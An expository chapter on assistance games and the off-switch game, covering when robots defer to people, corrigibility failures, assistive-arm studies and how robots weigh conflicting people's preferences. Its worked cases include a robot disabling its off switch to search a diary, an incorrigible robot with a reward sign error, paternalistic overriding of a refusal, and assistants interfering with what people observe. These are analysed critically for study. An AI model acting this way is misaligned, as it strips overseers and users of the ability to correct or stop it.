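An objection is just as useless to a robot that models it as a random event. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares such an objection to lightning striking the robot. If the chance of a stop doesn't depend on the newspapers, asking the person results in a random mix of going ahead and doing nothing, and the expected utility of that mix can't exceed that of the better option.

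### The assistance game

For an objection to matter, the robot has to be unsure what the person wants and treat her behaviour as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. At each step, the person and the robot receive the same reward:

R(s, h, r; θ)

Here s is the state, h and r are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for her preferences, such as the weights in her utility function. Only she knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as she acts. It always aims to maximize her utility, and only its estimate of that utility changes. For example, if she wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring her some rather than to want coffee itself.

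The person and the robot share the same reward, so she has a reason to teach it what she values. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that starts with every division of value between the two items equally likely, and takes her choice literally, would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

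Finding the best pair of strategies means solving a POMDP, which is usually too slow for problems of realistic size, but approximate methods have improved. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero (2025) as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the resident having finished with the newspapers:

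Act: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4

Switch off: 0

Defer to someone who never errs: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Deferring is best because she stops the robot in exactly the cases where acting would be bad. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the robot loses some of the good cases and lets some of the bad ones through:

Defer: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 2 + 0.4 × e × (−2) = 1.2 − 2e

Deferring yields more than acting only if e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5, her answer is no better than a coin toss, and deferring yields 0.2, compared with 0.4 for acting.

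The limit on e depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, acting yields 4p − 2 and deferring yields 2p − 2e, so deferring is better than acting only if e is below 1 − p:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer, e = 0 | Defer, e = 0.1 | Defer, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
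| 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

So with these stakes, a robot that favours acting will defer only to someone it expects to be wrong less often than itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a rational person, meaning one who allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Deferring is then never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The theorem is correct, but it helps the resident only if four assumptions hold:

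- She chooses according to her own utility.
- The robot's prior, its initial set of probabilities, leaves enough room for doubt.
- Her real utility function is among those the robot can consider.
- She knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

### A person who makes mistakes

The first assumption fails for a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

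That distinction is easy to miss in practice, because the calculation uses the error rate the robot assumes. Suppose an elderly resident would be wrong about her newspapers 5% of the time, but the robot puts it at 45%, perhaps because it often mishears her. Deferring would actually yield 1.1, but the robot calculates 0.3, so it goes ahead, which yields 0.4.

Errors also affect whether a robot should follow orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders and may then disobey her. They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. The best robot always obeys only if she is perfectly rational.

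In the earlier example, the robot inferred from the daughter's choice of route whether she was in a hurry or cared as much about not disturbing her mother as about saving time. Suppose she orders the hall route on five days and the route past the chair on the sixth. With the same numbers as before, the robot still assigns a 98% probability to her caring about disturbance, so it treats the sixth order as a mistake and takes the hall. If it is right about her, she is better off. But she may have sent it past the chair because she heard her mother call for help, and the robot's model has no feature for that.

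### A prior with too little doubt

A robot can also be wrong about how reliable its own judgement is. Suppose the resident has finished with the newspapers in 60% of such cases, but the robot puts the figure at 95%. If the resident errs 10% of the time, the robot calculates an expected utility of 1.8 for acting and 1.7 for deferring, so it acts. The true values are 0.4 for acting and 1.0 for deferring, so it should have deferred.

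A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants can defer when it would do better to act. If an action is good 95% of the time but the robot puts the chance at 50%, it will defer to a person who errs 20% of the time and get an average utility of 1.5, when acting would have averaged 1.8. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched their evidence. Adding uncertainty made them more likely to defer but eventually reduced the value they produced, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

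An overconfident robot may even leave a person unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one turn left. Of the two possible shapes, one needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

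Suppose she wants both at the side, but the robot gives this a probability of only 25%. She puts her block at the side. That is her only good move for the shape she wants, but it is one of two equally good moves for the other shape. The probability that she wants both at the side therefore rises to:

(1 × 0.25) / (1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 40%

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the other shape and puts the last block on top. She couldn't have prevented this by putting her own block on top, since that would already be wrong. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds.

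In the proposed repair, the robot also considers how the person would expect it to respond. If she wanted a block on top, she would put it there herself, because the robot would then know where the last block goes. So if she puts a block at the side, she must want both there. She now has a move for each shape that will produce it, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works if she is almost perfectly rational, every goal has its own distinguishing move, and she loses nothing by choosing that move.

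The method was checked by calculation, not with people, and it could do worse with people who don't know the convention. Suppose 25% of people want both blocks at the side, and the rest choose between their two good moves at random. The repaired robot then builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the original. But anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the repaired robot, whereas nobody can get both blocks at the side from the original. Being able to get either shape seems worth some early mistakes, at least with blocks.

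### An objection the robot can't explain

The third assumption fails when the robot's hypothesis space is wrong, as with the missing features in the previous section. Suppose a robot scores curtains only by how much light they let in. It can represent a preference for more light or for less, but no weight on light makes half-open curtains the best choice. If the resident asks the robot to leave the curtains half open, and it acts only on its estimate of her utility, it will never comply.

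Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. Robots with them obeyed more often than a robot with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys an initial set of orders (ten in the simulations) and checks whether each order, taken alone, would be the best choice under some set of weights. If too many orders fail this check, the robot goes on obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. It would catch the problem with the curtains but not the daughter's order to pass the chair, which the robot can explain by supposing she was in a hurry.

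A programming error can leave a robot with no reason to defer to a person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Her orders also can't teach it which value applies, because by its faulty scores she should recommend the risky action either way.

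The fault and the −50 payoff coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person expects a loss whatever she does. Adding a stop command doesn't change this if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Rewarding the robot for stopping doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough reward makes a working robot switch itself off too. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified mechanism that can override the rest of the robot's software.

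### When each knows something the other doesn't

The fourth assumption, that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, often fails even when both are competent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a software assistant that obtains code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

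| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse when she has the old version, where running the code averages −1, and agree when she has the new one, where it averages +2. Refusing yields 0, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user, the assistant's best strategy is sometimes to act without giving her a chance to object.

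Giving the user more information can lead the assistant to defer to her less often. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the user knows only roughly which version she has, the best assistant asks her about both kinds of code. When she knows exactly, it asks about only one, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

Telling the user everything the assistant knows does help, because the assistant can then always leave the decision to her without lowering expected utility. In the first example, a user who knew both versions would allow only the +3 and the +5, for an average of 2. A robot that asks permission should therefore also report what it has found. Letting it send only a few possible messages may not be enough, because Garber and colleagues prove that adding a message to a limited set can make the best assistant defer less.

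Sharing people's goal also doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep them informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person observes, even when the person acts optimally.

### The cost of asking and of stopping

The off-switch game also assumes that asking doesn't bother the person and happens only once. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) shows that small changes to these assumptions can remove the robot's reason to defer. A robot that is 95% sure about the newspapers gains only 0.1 by asking someone who never errs. If answering bothers her by more than that, the robot should go ahead without asking. This is reasonable for newspapers, because few people want a robot that asks about every sheet of paper, but the same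 calculation applies to decisions she would insist on making herself.

Another assumption is that the robot can learn what she wants only from whether she stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide. Suppose it could search her diary to find out whether she needs the newspapers, and that searching reduced its utility by 0.1. This would yield 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If she errs more than 5% of the time, that is better than deferring to her. Her privacy would count against the search only if the robot's utility function included it.

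Finally, the game gives switching off a value of 0, but stopping can do harm. If a robot is helping the resident out of a chair and she shouts "stop", it should lower her gently rather than let go. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them.

### What users of assistive arms prefer

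These calculations all omit the value a person may place on deciding for herself. Research on assistive arms, robot arms for people with limited use of their own, suggests this value can be large. Such an arm can work under the user's direct control, by itself, or under *shared control*, which combines her commands with the robot's.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared direct control with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for direct control. A robot that used effort as its only measure of comfort would have chosen full autonomy, even though people were less satisfied with it on average.

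In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm movement rated how much automation they wanted, from 0 for none to 10 for a fully autonomous robot. The most common answer was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest ones. Participants explained that they wanted to stay independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

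Direct control, where the user commands every movement, also has serious drawbacks and can make users more dependent on other people. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) explains that a user whose input controls one movement at a time has to switch between six modes to position and turn the arm's hand. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) cites three daily users of a commercial arm who had given up using it for tasks such as eating because of the switching, and relied on caregivers instead.

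*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) reports on interviews and observations in people's homes. Participants wanted time alone without a caregiver, which requires a capable robot. They also wanted to control the robot at all times, and were wary of what a fully autonomous one might do when it failed.

*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) notes that users tend to reject highly autonomous robots that make more errors. It is unclear whether people object only to the errors, which better robots would fix, or also to losing control. If they also dislike losing control, they might reject even a robot that never erred. To find out, researchers would have to compare direct control with autonomy that makes no more errors than the user does.

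### Is control one more thing to weigh?

One answer is to add control to the utility function as another feature. Suppose losing control of an assistive arm lowers a resident's utility by 5. The effort of taking a drink lowers it by 6 if she steers the arm and by 2 if the arm works by itself, so she steers, because 6 is less than 2 + 5. The effort of eating a whole meal lowers it by 20 if she steers and by 6 if the arm works by itself, so she lets the arm work by itself, because 6 + 5 is less than 20.

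This approach explains why the same person may want control for one task and help with another, and it allows for differences between people. It also accounts for what someone can lose by having to control the robot directly, such as the ability to eat without a caregiver.

But suppose that halfway through the meal she tells the arm to stop. If stopping means she must steer it for the other half, the robot compares 10 with 3 + 5 and keeps feeding her. This is *paternalism*, overriding someone's choice for her own good. A defender of weighing would say that the robot would stop if it had the right numbers, because being fed against her will is far worse than −5, and her objection is itself strong evidence of this.

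The other answer is that her refusal limits what the robot may do, whatever the sum comes to. On this view, the robot may not go on even if it correctly calculates that she would be better off, because it is her body and her meal. There is also a practical argument that if control is only one feature in the sum, whether the robot stops depends on its estimate of her weights, which she may have no way to correct, as in the game with the blocks.

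Treating refusal as a limit has its own difficulties. It needs an exception for the toddler, and probably for someone who is badly confused, so somebody must decide who is competent to refuse. It can also leave a person worse off when she refuses by mistake. And it gives her a right to stop the robot, but not to make it do whatever she orders.

The studies of assistive arms measure what people prefer, so they can't settle whether a person's control is one feature in the robot's utility function or their refusal is a limit on what the robot may do. Nobody in those studies wanted the highest levels of automation, but if control is a feature, that finding might change as robots improve. A robot that treats refusal as a limit still couldn't force help on someone who refused it, even if everyone else had come to prefer fully autonomous robots.

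When help mainly affects the person herself, it seems better for the robot to treat her refusal as a limit than to weigh it against other factors. A competent adult who wrongly refuses a spoonful of soup loses little and can change her mind, but if the robot wrongly overrides her, she can no longer correct it. Most of the advantages of weighing remain if she chooses how much the robot does by itself and it weighs effort, time and comfort within that choice.

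Whether the robot should yield is less clear when a person asks it in the morning to insist on her exercises and then refuses them in the afternoon. A robot that weighs her control over the decision as one feature of its utility function can estimate which choice serves her better, but one that treats her refusal as a limit on its actions needs a rule for which of her two decisions counts.

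## Whose utility counts when people disagree?

Refusing a spoonful of soup mainly affects the person who refuses it, but vacuuming affects everyone within earshot. One flatmate may tell the robot to start vacuuming while the other tells it to stop. The robot then needs some way to weigh their preferences against each other, even if it knows exactly what each wants.

### Who has a stake in what the robot does

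A household robot's actions can matter to at least five kinds of people or organisations:

- *The owner* paid for it and may not live with it, like a daughter who buys a robot for her mother.
- *The users* give it instructions and live with the results.
- *Bystanders*, such as visitors and the neighbour downstairs, are affected without having agreed to anything.
- *The maker* wants to sell robots and avoid lawsuits, and usually writes the utility function.
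- *The regulator* sets rules on behalf of people who may never meet this particular robot.

Knox and colleagues give a longer list for self-driving cars, including taxi companies, cyclists, people who live along the road and research funders. They expect the weight given to each group's interests to differ between manufacturers, and between regions for the same car, because values and driving culture vary. A designer could write a separate utility function for each setting or a single function that takes the setting as an input, but somebody has to choose the weights in both cases.

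Bystanders are the easiest people to leave out. A robot that learns from demonstrations, pushes and ratings learns from people with access to it, which excludes the neighbour downstairs. Unless a designer adds a term for her to the utility function, the robot will take her sleep into account only as far as its users do.

### Adding, protecting the worst-off and multiplying

Suppose Ruth and Omar share a flat. Ruth is allergic to dust and wants the robot to vacuum now. Omar works nights and is trying to sleep. With invented utilities, their options are:

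| Option | Ruth | Omar | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| This evening | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Not today | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The *utilitarian* rule picks the option with the highest sum, so the robot vacuums now. Compared with vacuuming in the evening, Ruth gains 5 and Omar loses 4. If they face the same choice every day for a month, the robot wakes Omar every day, because the sum doesn't depend on whether the same person always loses.

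The *egalitarian* rule picks the option that gives the worst-off person the most utility, so the robot waits until evening. This protects Omar, but it ignores the better-off person's utility. The rule would choose the evening over an option worth 100 to Ruth and 3.9 to Omar, because 3.9 is less than the evening's lowest utility of 4.

The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the utilities, and it also picks the evening. Doubling one person's utility makes up for halving the other's, so the rule would accept the option worth 100 and 3.9. It would never pick an option that leaves somebody with 0 if another option gives everyone a positive utility.

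### Are Ruth's units the same size as Omar's?

The sum gives a clear answer only if one unit of utility means the same for both people. Suppose the robot had recorded Omar's utilities as 3, 15 and 21 instead of 1, 5 and 7. His preferences would be the same, since the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility. But the sums would now be 12 for now, 19 for the evening and 21 for not today, so the robot wouldn't vacuum today.

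After this change, the egalitarian rule still picks the evening, but rescaling can alter its choice too. If Omar's numbers are multiplied by five, vacuuming now gives Ruth 9 and Omar 5, while vacuuming in the evening gives Ruth 4 and Omar 25. The lowest utility is 5 now and 4 in the evening, so the robot vacuums now and wakes Omar. On this scale, he looks well enough off even when woken that the rule favors Ruth.

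Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number never changes which option has the highest Nash product, because it multiplies every product by the same amount. However, the product depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. If Ruth's utilities were all 20 higher, the products would be 29, 120 and 140, and the robot would not vacuum today. Each person's zero should therefore be the utility they would get without an agreement, though Ruth and Omar may also dispute what that is. The rule also has to exclude options that leave anyone below zero, since two negative numbers have a positive product.

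Economists have long disagreed about whether people's utilities can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow, who held that such comparisons have "no meaning". Amartya Sen argued that someone ranking policies for a whole society may be justified in using measures of welfare that can be compared between people, and may even need them.

A designer could try to avoid the dispute by putting everyone on a standard scale. One way is to make each person's utilities add up to the same total. Another is to give each person's best option 1 and the worst 0. These methods can disagree:

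| Method | Now | This evening | Not today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Best is 1, worst is 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| The same, with 3 a.m. as a fourth option | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

In the last row, vacuuming at 3 a.m. on Omar's night off is worth 0 to Ruth and −20 to him. Nobody would choose it, but including it makes his other options score almost the same, so the option with the highest sum changes from vacuuming in the evening to vacuuming now. Standard scales also give everyone about the same influence, even if dust gives one person an asthma attack and noise only mildly annoys the other.

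Money is not a neutral scale either, because a rich resident can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same discomfort. It seems better to compare directly how much each person is affected, using evidence such as an asthma attack or a lost night's sleep. These comparisons are rough, but people who live together make them all the time.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. It has three premises:

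1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better all things considered, satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows the result.)

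It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people who receive fruit. The same proof works for Ruth and Omar. Each has a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and V(r, o) is the overall value when Ruth gets r and Omar gets o, with V(0, 0) = 0.

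Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ruth r and Omar o, while tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ruth r and Omar 0, while tails gives Ruth 0 and Omar o. Each person has the same chances in both, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good:

½V(r, o) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(r, 0) + ½V(0, o)

V(r, o) = V(r, 0) + V(0, o)

If Omar gets 0 whatever happens, only Ruth's utility matters. For her, getting r for certain is as good as a chance r of her best outcome and otherwise her worst, so V(r, 0) = r × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Omar. Writing w for V(1, 0) and v for V(0, 1) gives:

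V(r, o) = w × r + v × o

Anyone who rejects a weighted sum must therefore reject at least one premise. Suppose the robot has time to clean one bedroom properly, which is worth 10 to its occupant and 0 to the other person. It could toss a coin to choose the room, or clean half of each room, which is worth 4 to each person. Both people prefer the toss because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But the toss always leaves one person with 0, so a robot that applies the egalitarian rule to the outcomes will clean half of each room, against both people's wishes.

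The robot could instead apply the egalitarian rule to expected utilities, which would lead it to choose the coin toss. But it would then rank the toss above both of its possible outcomes, cleaning Ruth's room and cleaning Omar's, which violates the independence axiom. Some critics of Harsanyi think the axiom is at fault, because tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving Ruth the clean room.

The third premise is also doubtful when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Ruth and Omar both want the robot to try the stairs. Ruth is sure it will reach the top and clean her study, while Omar is sure it will fall and be replaced by a quieter one. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to let it try.

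A different objection concerns what the sum adds up, even if all three premises hold. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe which gambles are better for a person, but Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that nothing in the theorem makes them a measure of well-being. Suppose well-being can be measured separately, and each person's utility is its square root. The robot can give one person a well-being of 100 and the other 0, or give both 36. Total well-being is higher in the first case (100 against 72), but total utility is higher in the second (12 against 10). A robot that adds these utilities satisfies Harsanyi's premises but favours the worse-off, whereas utilitarians want to maximize total well-being.

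Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is mostly about words, because "well-being" never had a precise enough meaning to make this objection substantive. There are several ways to put numbers on how well someone's life is going, and she argues that Harsanyi was entitled to choose the one based on gambles.

She does accept the further criticism that the theorem supports only a weighted sum and doesn't determine the weights. This is the bigger problem for a robot. Tripling Omar's utilities has the same effect on the sum as tripling his weight, so the theorem is consistent with both a robot that vacuums now and one that doesn't vacuum today.

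Harsanyi's other well-known argument does treat people equally. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any of the people affected and wants the best for himself. With the original numbers, an observer who might be Ruth or Omar expects a utility of 5 from vacuuming now, 4.5 from vacuuming in the evening and 3.5 from not vacuuming today, so he chooses vacuuming now, which also has the highest sum. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people in this position would protect themselves against the worst case, which here means choosing the evening. Both versions require the observer to compare Ruth's utility with Omar's.

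### Why people overstate their preferences

So far, the robot has known everyone's utilities. If it has to ask for them, Omar can report 3, 15 and 21 when his true utilities on the agreed scale are 1, 5 and 7. The robot then finds that "not today" has the highest sum, and Omar gets 7 instead of 1. Ruth can respond by tripling her own numbers, which makes the robot vacuum now again. Each has a reason to exaggerate regardless of what the other does, and the robot learns less and less from their reports.

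The other two rules don't prevent this, although they reward a different lie, which is to understate how well the compromise suits you. If Ruth claims that the evening is worth only 0.5 to her, the lower of the two utilities for the evening falls to 0.5 and their product falls to 2.5. Both are below the figures for vacuuming now, so both rules choose vacuuming now, and Ruth gets 9 instead of 4.

The assistance game with one person avoids this because the robot has the same utility function as the person, who therefore gains by teaching it accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. The robot maximizes a combination of everyone's utilities, such as the sum or the utility of the worst-off person, but each person still cares only about their own.

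They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this game. A method is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that, when people may have any preferences, a method that doesn't use chance can be straightforward only if it limits the possible results to two or lets one person decide. Using chance helps little, because to remain straightforward the robot can still only choose at random among methods that each meet one of these conditions.

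Watching people instead of asking them doesn't solve the problem. A common learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations it has seen. Suppose Ruth wants 30 minutes of vacuuming a day and Omar wants 20. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot vacuums for 25 minutes. But if Omar demonstrates 10 minutes, the average is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, exactly what he wants. In general, with N people, someone who wants the average to equal x should demonstrate:

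N × x − the total of everyone else's demonstrations

In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a program can efficiently find the best misleading demonstration, even for tasks with many steps. They tested this on simulated people in a small grid world, which is evidence that the method can be manipulated but not that residents would manipulate it. As a real-world comparison, they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages.

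Even honest demonstrations can leave out a good compromise. If Ruth and Omar each demonstrate only their favourite option, the robot observes "now" and "not today" but never "this evening". It cannot tell that this evening is almost as good as the favourite for one of them and tolerable for the other.

### Making a lie cost something

Demonstrations may also have consequences for the people who give them. If Omar has to do the vacuuming himself for the first month and stops after 10 minutes to mislead the robot, he has to live with the dust. The follow-up paper represents his total utility as:

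β × (utility of his own demonstration) + (expected utility of what the robot then does)

β is how much the demonstration matters to a person relative to the robot's later behaviour, and is unrelated to the rationality parameter. Suppose each person makes a single choice and all utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who demonstrates anything but a favourite loses at least β and gains at most M from changing the robot's behaviour. So if β is greater than M, honesty is the best strategy, whatever rule the robot uses.

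This condition is hard to meet. Ruth's highest utility is 9, so the demonstration would have to matter more than nine times as much as what the robot does afterwards. A month of vacuuming could hardly matter that much if the robot will then vacuum for years.

Smaller consequences still reduce manipulation. For a vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the manipulable share of possible preferences falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1. So a robot should probably learn more from how people run their own homes than from what they do in a training session, where exaggeration has no consequences for them.

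### Weighing arguments instead of utilities

Some systems ask people for reasons. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tests older people's balance and walking to assess their frailty. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the person being tested doesn't.

The robot draws a diagram in which arguments support or attack each option and sometimes each other. Every argument and option has a base score b between 0 and 1. To find an option's final strength, the robot subtracts the strength of everything that attacks it from the strength of everything that supports it. If E is the result, then:

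strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

In one example, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the test, and the patient objects that she is short of time. All base scores are 0.5, so E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives repeating a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the test.

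Then the patient loses her balance, and the robot adds the argument that she may fall, with a strength of 0.6. This lowers E for repeating to −0.1 and the strength of repeating to 0.495. Not repeating has a strength of 0.505, so the robot changes its decision. Anyone can see why from the diagram, which is an advantage over a learned utility function.

But people can still gain by exaggerating. In another example, a caregiver opposes repeating the test because their schedule is full, and scores this argument 0.9. The patient wants an accurate result and scores her argument 0.7, so she loses. She would have won if she had scored it 0.95. People who can think of more arguments also have an advantage, which is worrying when someone in the disagreement is confused or unwell.

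Civit and colleagues suggest adding a check for users who manipulate the system. They also warn that giving more weight to caregivers' medical arguments could improve decisions but put patients' autonomy at risk. They developed the arguments with healthcare professionals and patients, but evaluated the system by calculation, without a trial of its decisions. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test, 83% of the possible combinations of arguments led to a decision not to repeat it. Many of those combinations may never occur, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often real patients would get their way.

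The patient who was short of time initially lost to the caregiver, 0.4 to 0.6. If a competent adult's refusal should settle what happens to her own body, the robot shouldn't have weighed her reasons against the caregiver's. The method seems better suited to Ruth and Omar's disagreement, because the result affects them both.

### Serving whoever gave the order

A simpler policy is to follow the preferences of the person who gave the instruction. In *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a user tells a robot to put an apple in the sink while somebody else is washing their hands there. The robot could wait, look for another sink, ask the user or tell the other person to leave. According to the paper, telling the other person to leave is the best choice if the user is in a hurry.

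COMMET deals with four kinds of conflict: the object is missing, its state prevents the task, another person is in the way, or another person tries to give the robot instructions. The user first chooses a response to each of 20 example conflicts and rates how urgent each one is. When the robot meets a new conflict, a language model summarizes these answers and predicts what the user would want.

The robot first has to notice the conflict. In tests on 224 recorded situations, the best version classified 87% correctly in about 1.8 seconds, compared with 74% in 5 seconds for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Its accuracy fell to 77% on situations that contained a conflict. Li and colleagues designed a way for users to rate the predicted responses, but the accuracy figures measure only conflict detection.

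The system assigns no utility to the person at the sink. Her interests count only if the user chooses a considerate response, so an impatient user's robot sends people away. That may be acceptable in a family, where the user has to face her afterwards, but it is a poor rule for strangers.

### Dividing a robot's help

People can also disagree about who should get the robot's help. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that distributes resources among people whose skill it has to learn. Maximizing the team's output would favour the most skilled person, so they had the robot guarantee each person a minimum share.

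Suppose a robot can add 10 parts an hour by helping only a fast worker, or 6 by helping only a slow one. If each worker must get at least 30% of the robot's help, the most it can add is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 parts an hour, which is 1.2 fewer than if it helped only the fast worker.

In a large user study, Claure and colleagues found that how fairly a system distributed resources significantly affected people's trust in it. A designer who counts only output misses this effect. But equal help isn't always fair, since a resident who can't walk may need most of a household robot's time.

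### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Self-driving cars raise the same conflict between strangers, with much higher stakes. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports online surveys of people in the United States. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers whatever the harm to others. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if a law required it to sacrifice its passengers in such cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

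Harsanyi's observer helps explain the difference. This observer has an equal chance of being any of the eleven people, and so has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car sacrifices its passenger and a 10 in 11 chance if it doesn't. A buyer knows she would be the passenger.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) later collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Participants strongly favoured sparing more lives, which supports the first half of the earlier finding. They judged what a car should do rather than which car they would buy, so the experiment didn't test the second half. Preferences also differed by region, including a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old in a group of mostly Asian countries, so no single set of weights would match all the answers.

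Both projects used imaginary dilemmas, and their participants had nothing at stake. Real cars more often have to decide how fast to drive and when to give way, and people disagree about those decisions too.

### Disputes on roads and pavements

In October 2025, Reuters reported that the US road safety regulator was seeking information from Tesla about "Mad Max", a driver-assistance mode that drives faster than the company's other modes. The regulator said the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for driving. A driver who selects such a mode gets a shorter journey, but other road users share the risk without having chosen it.

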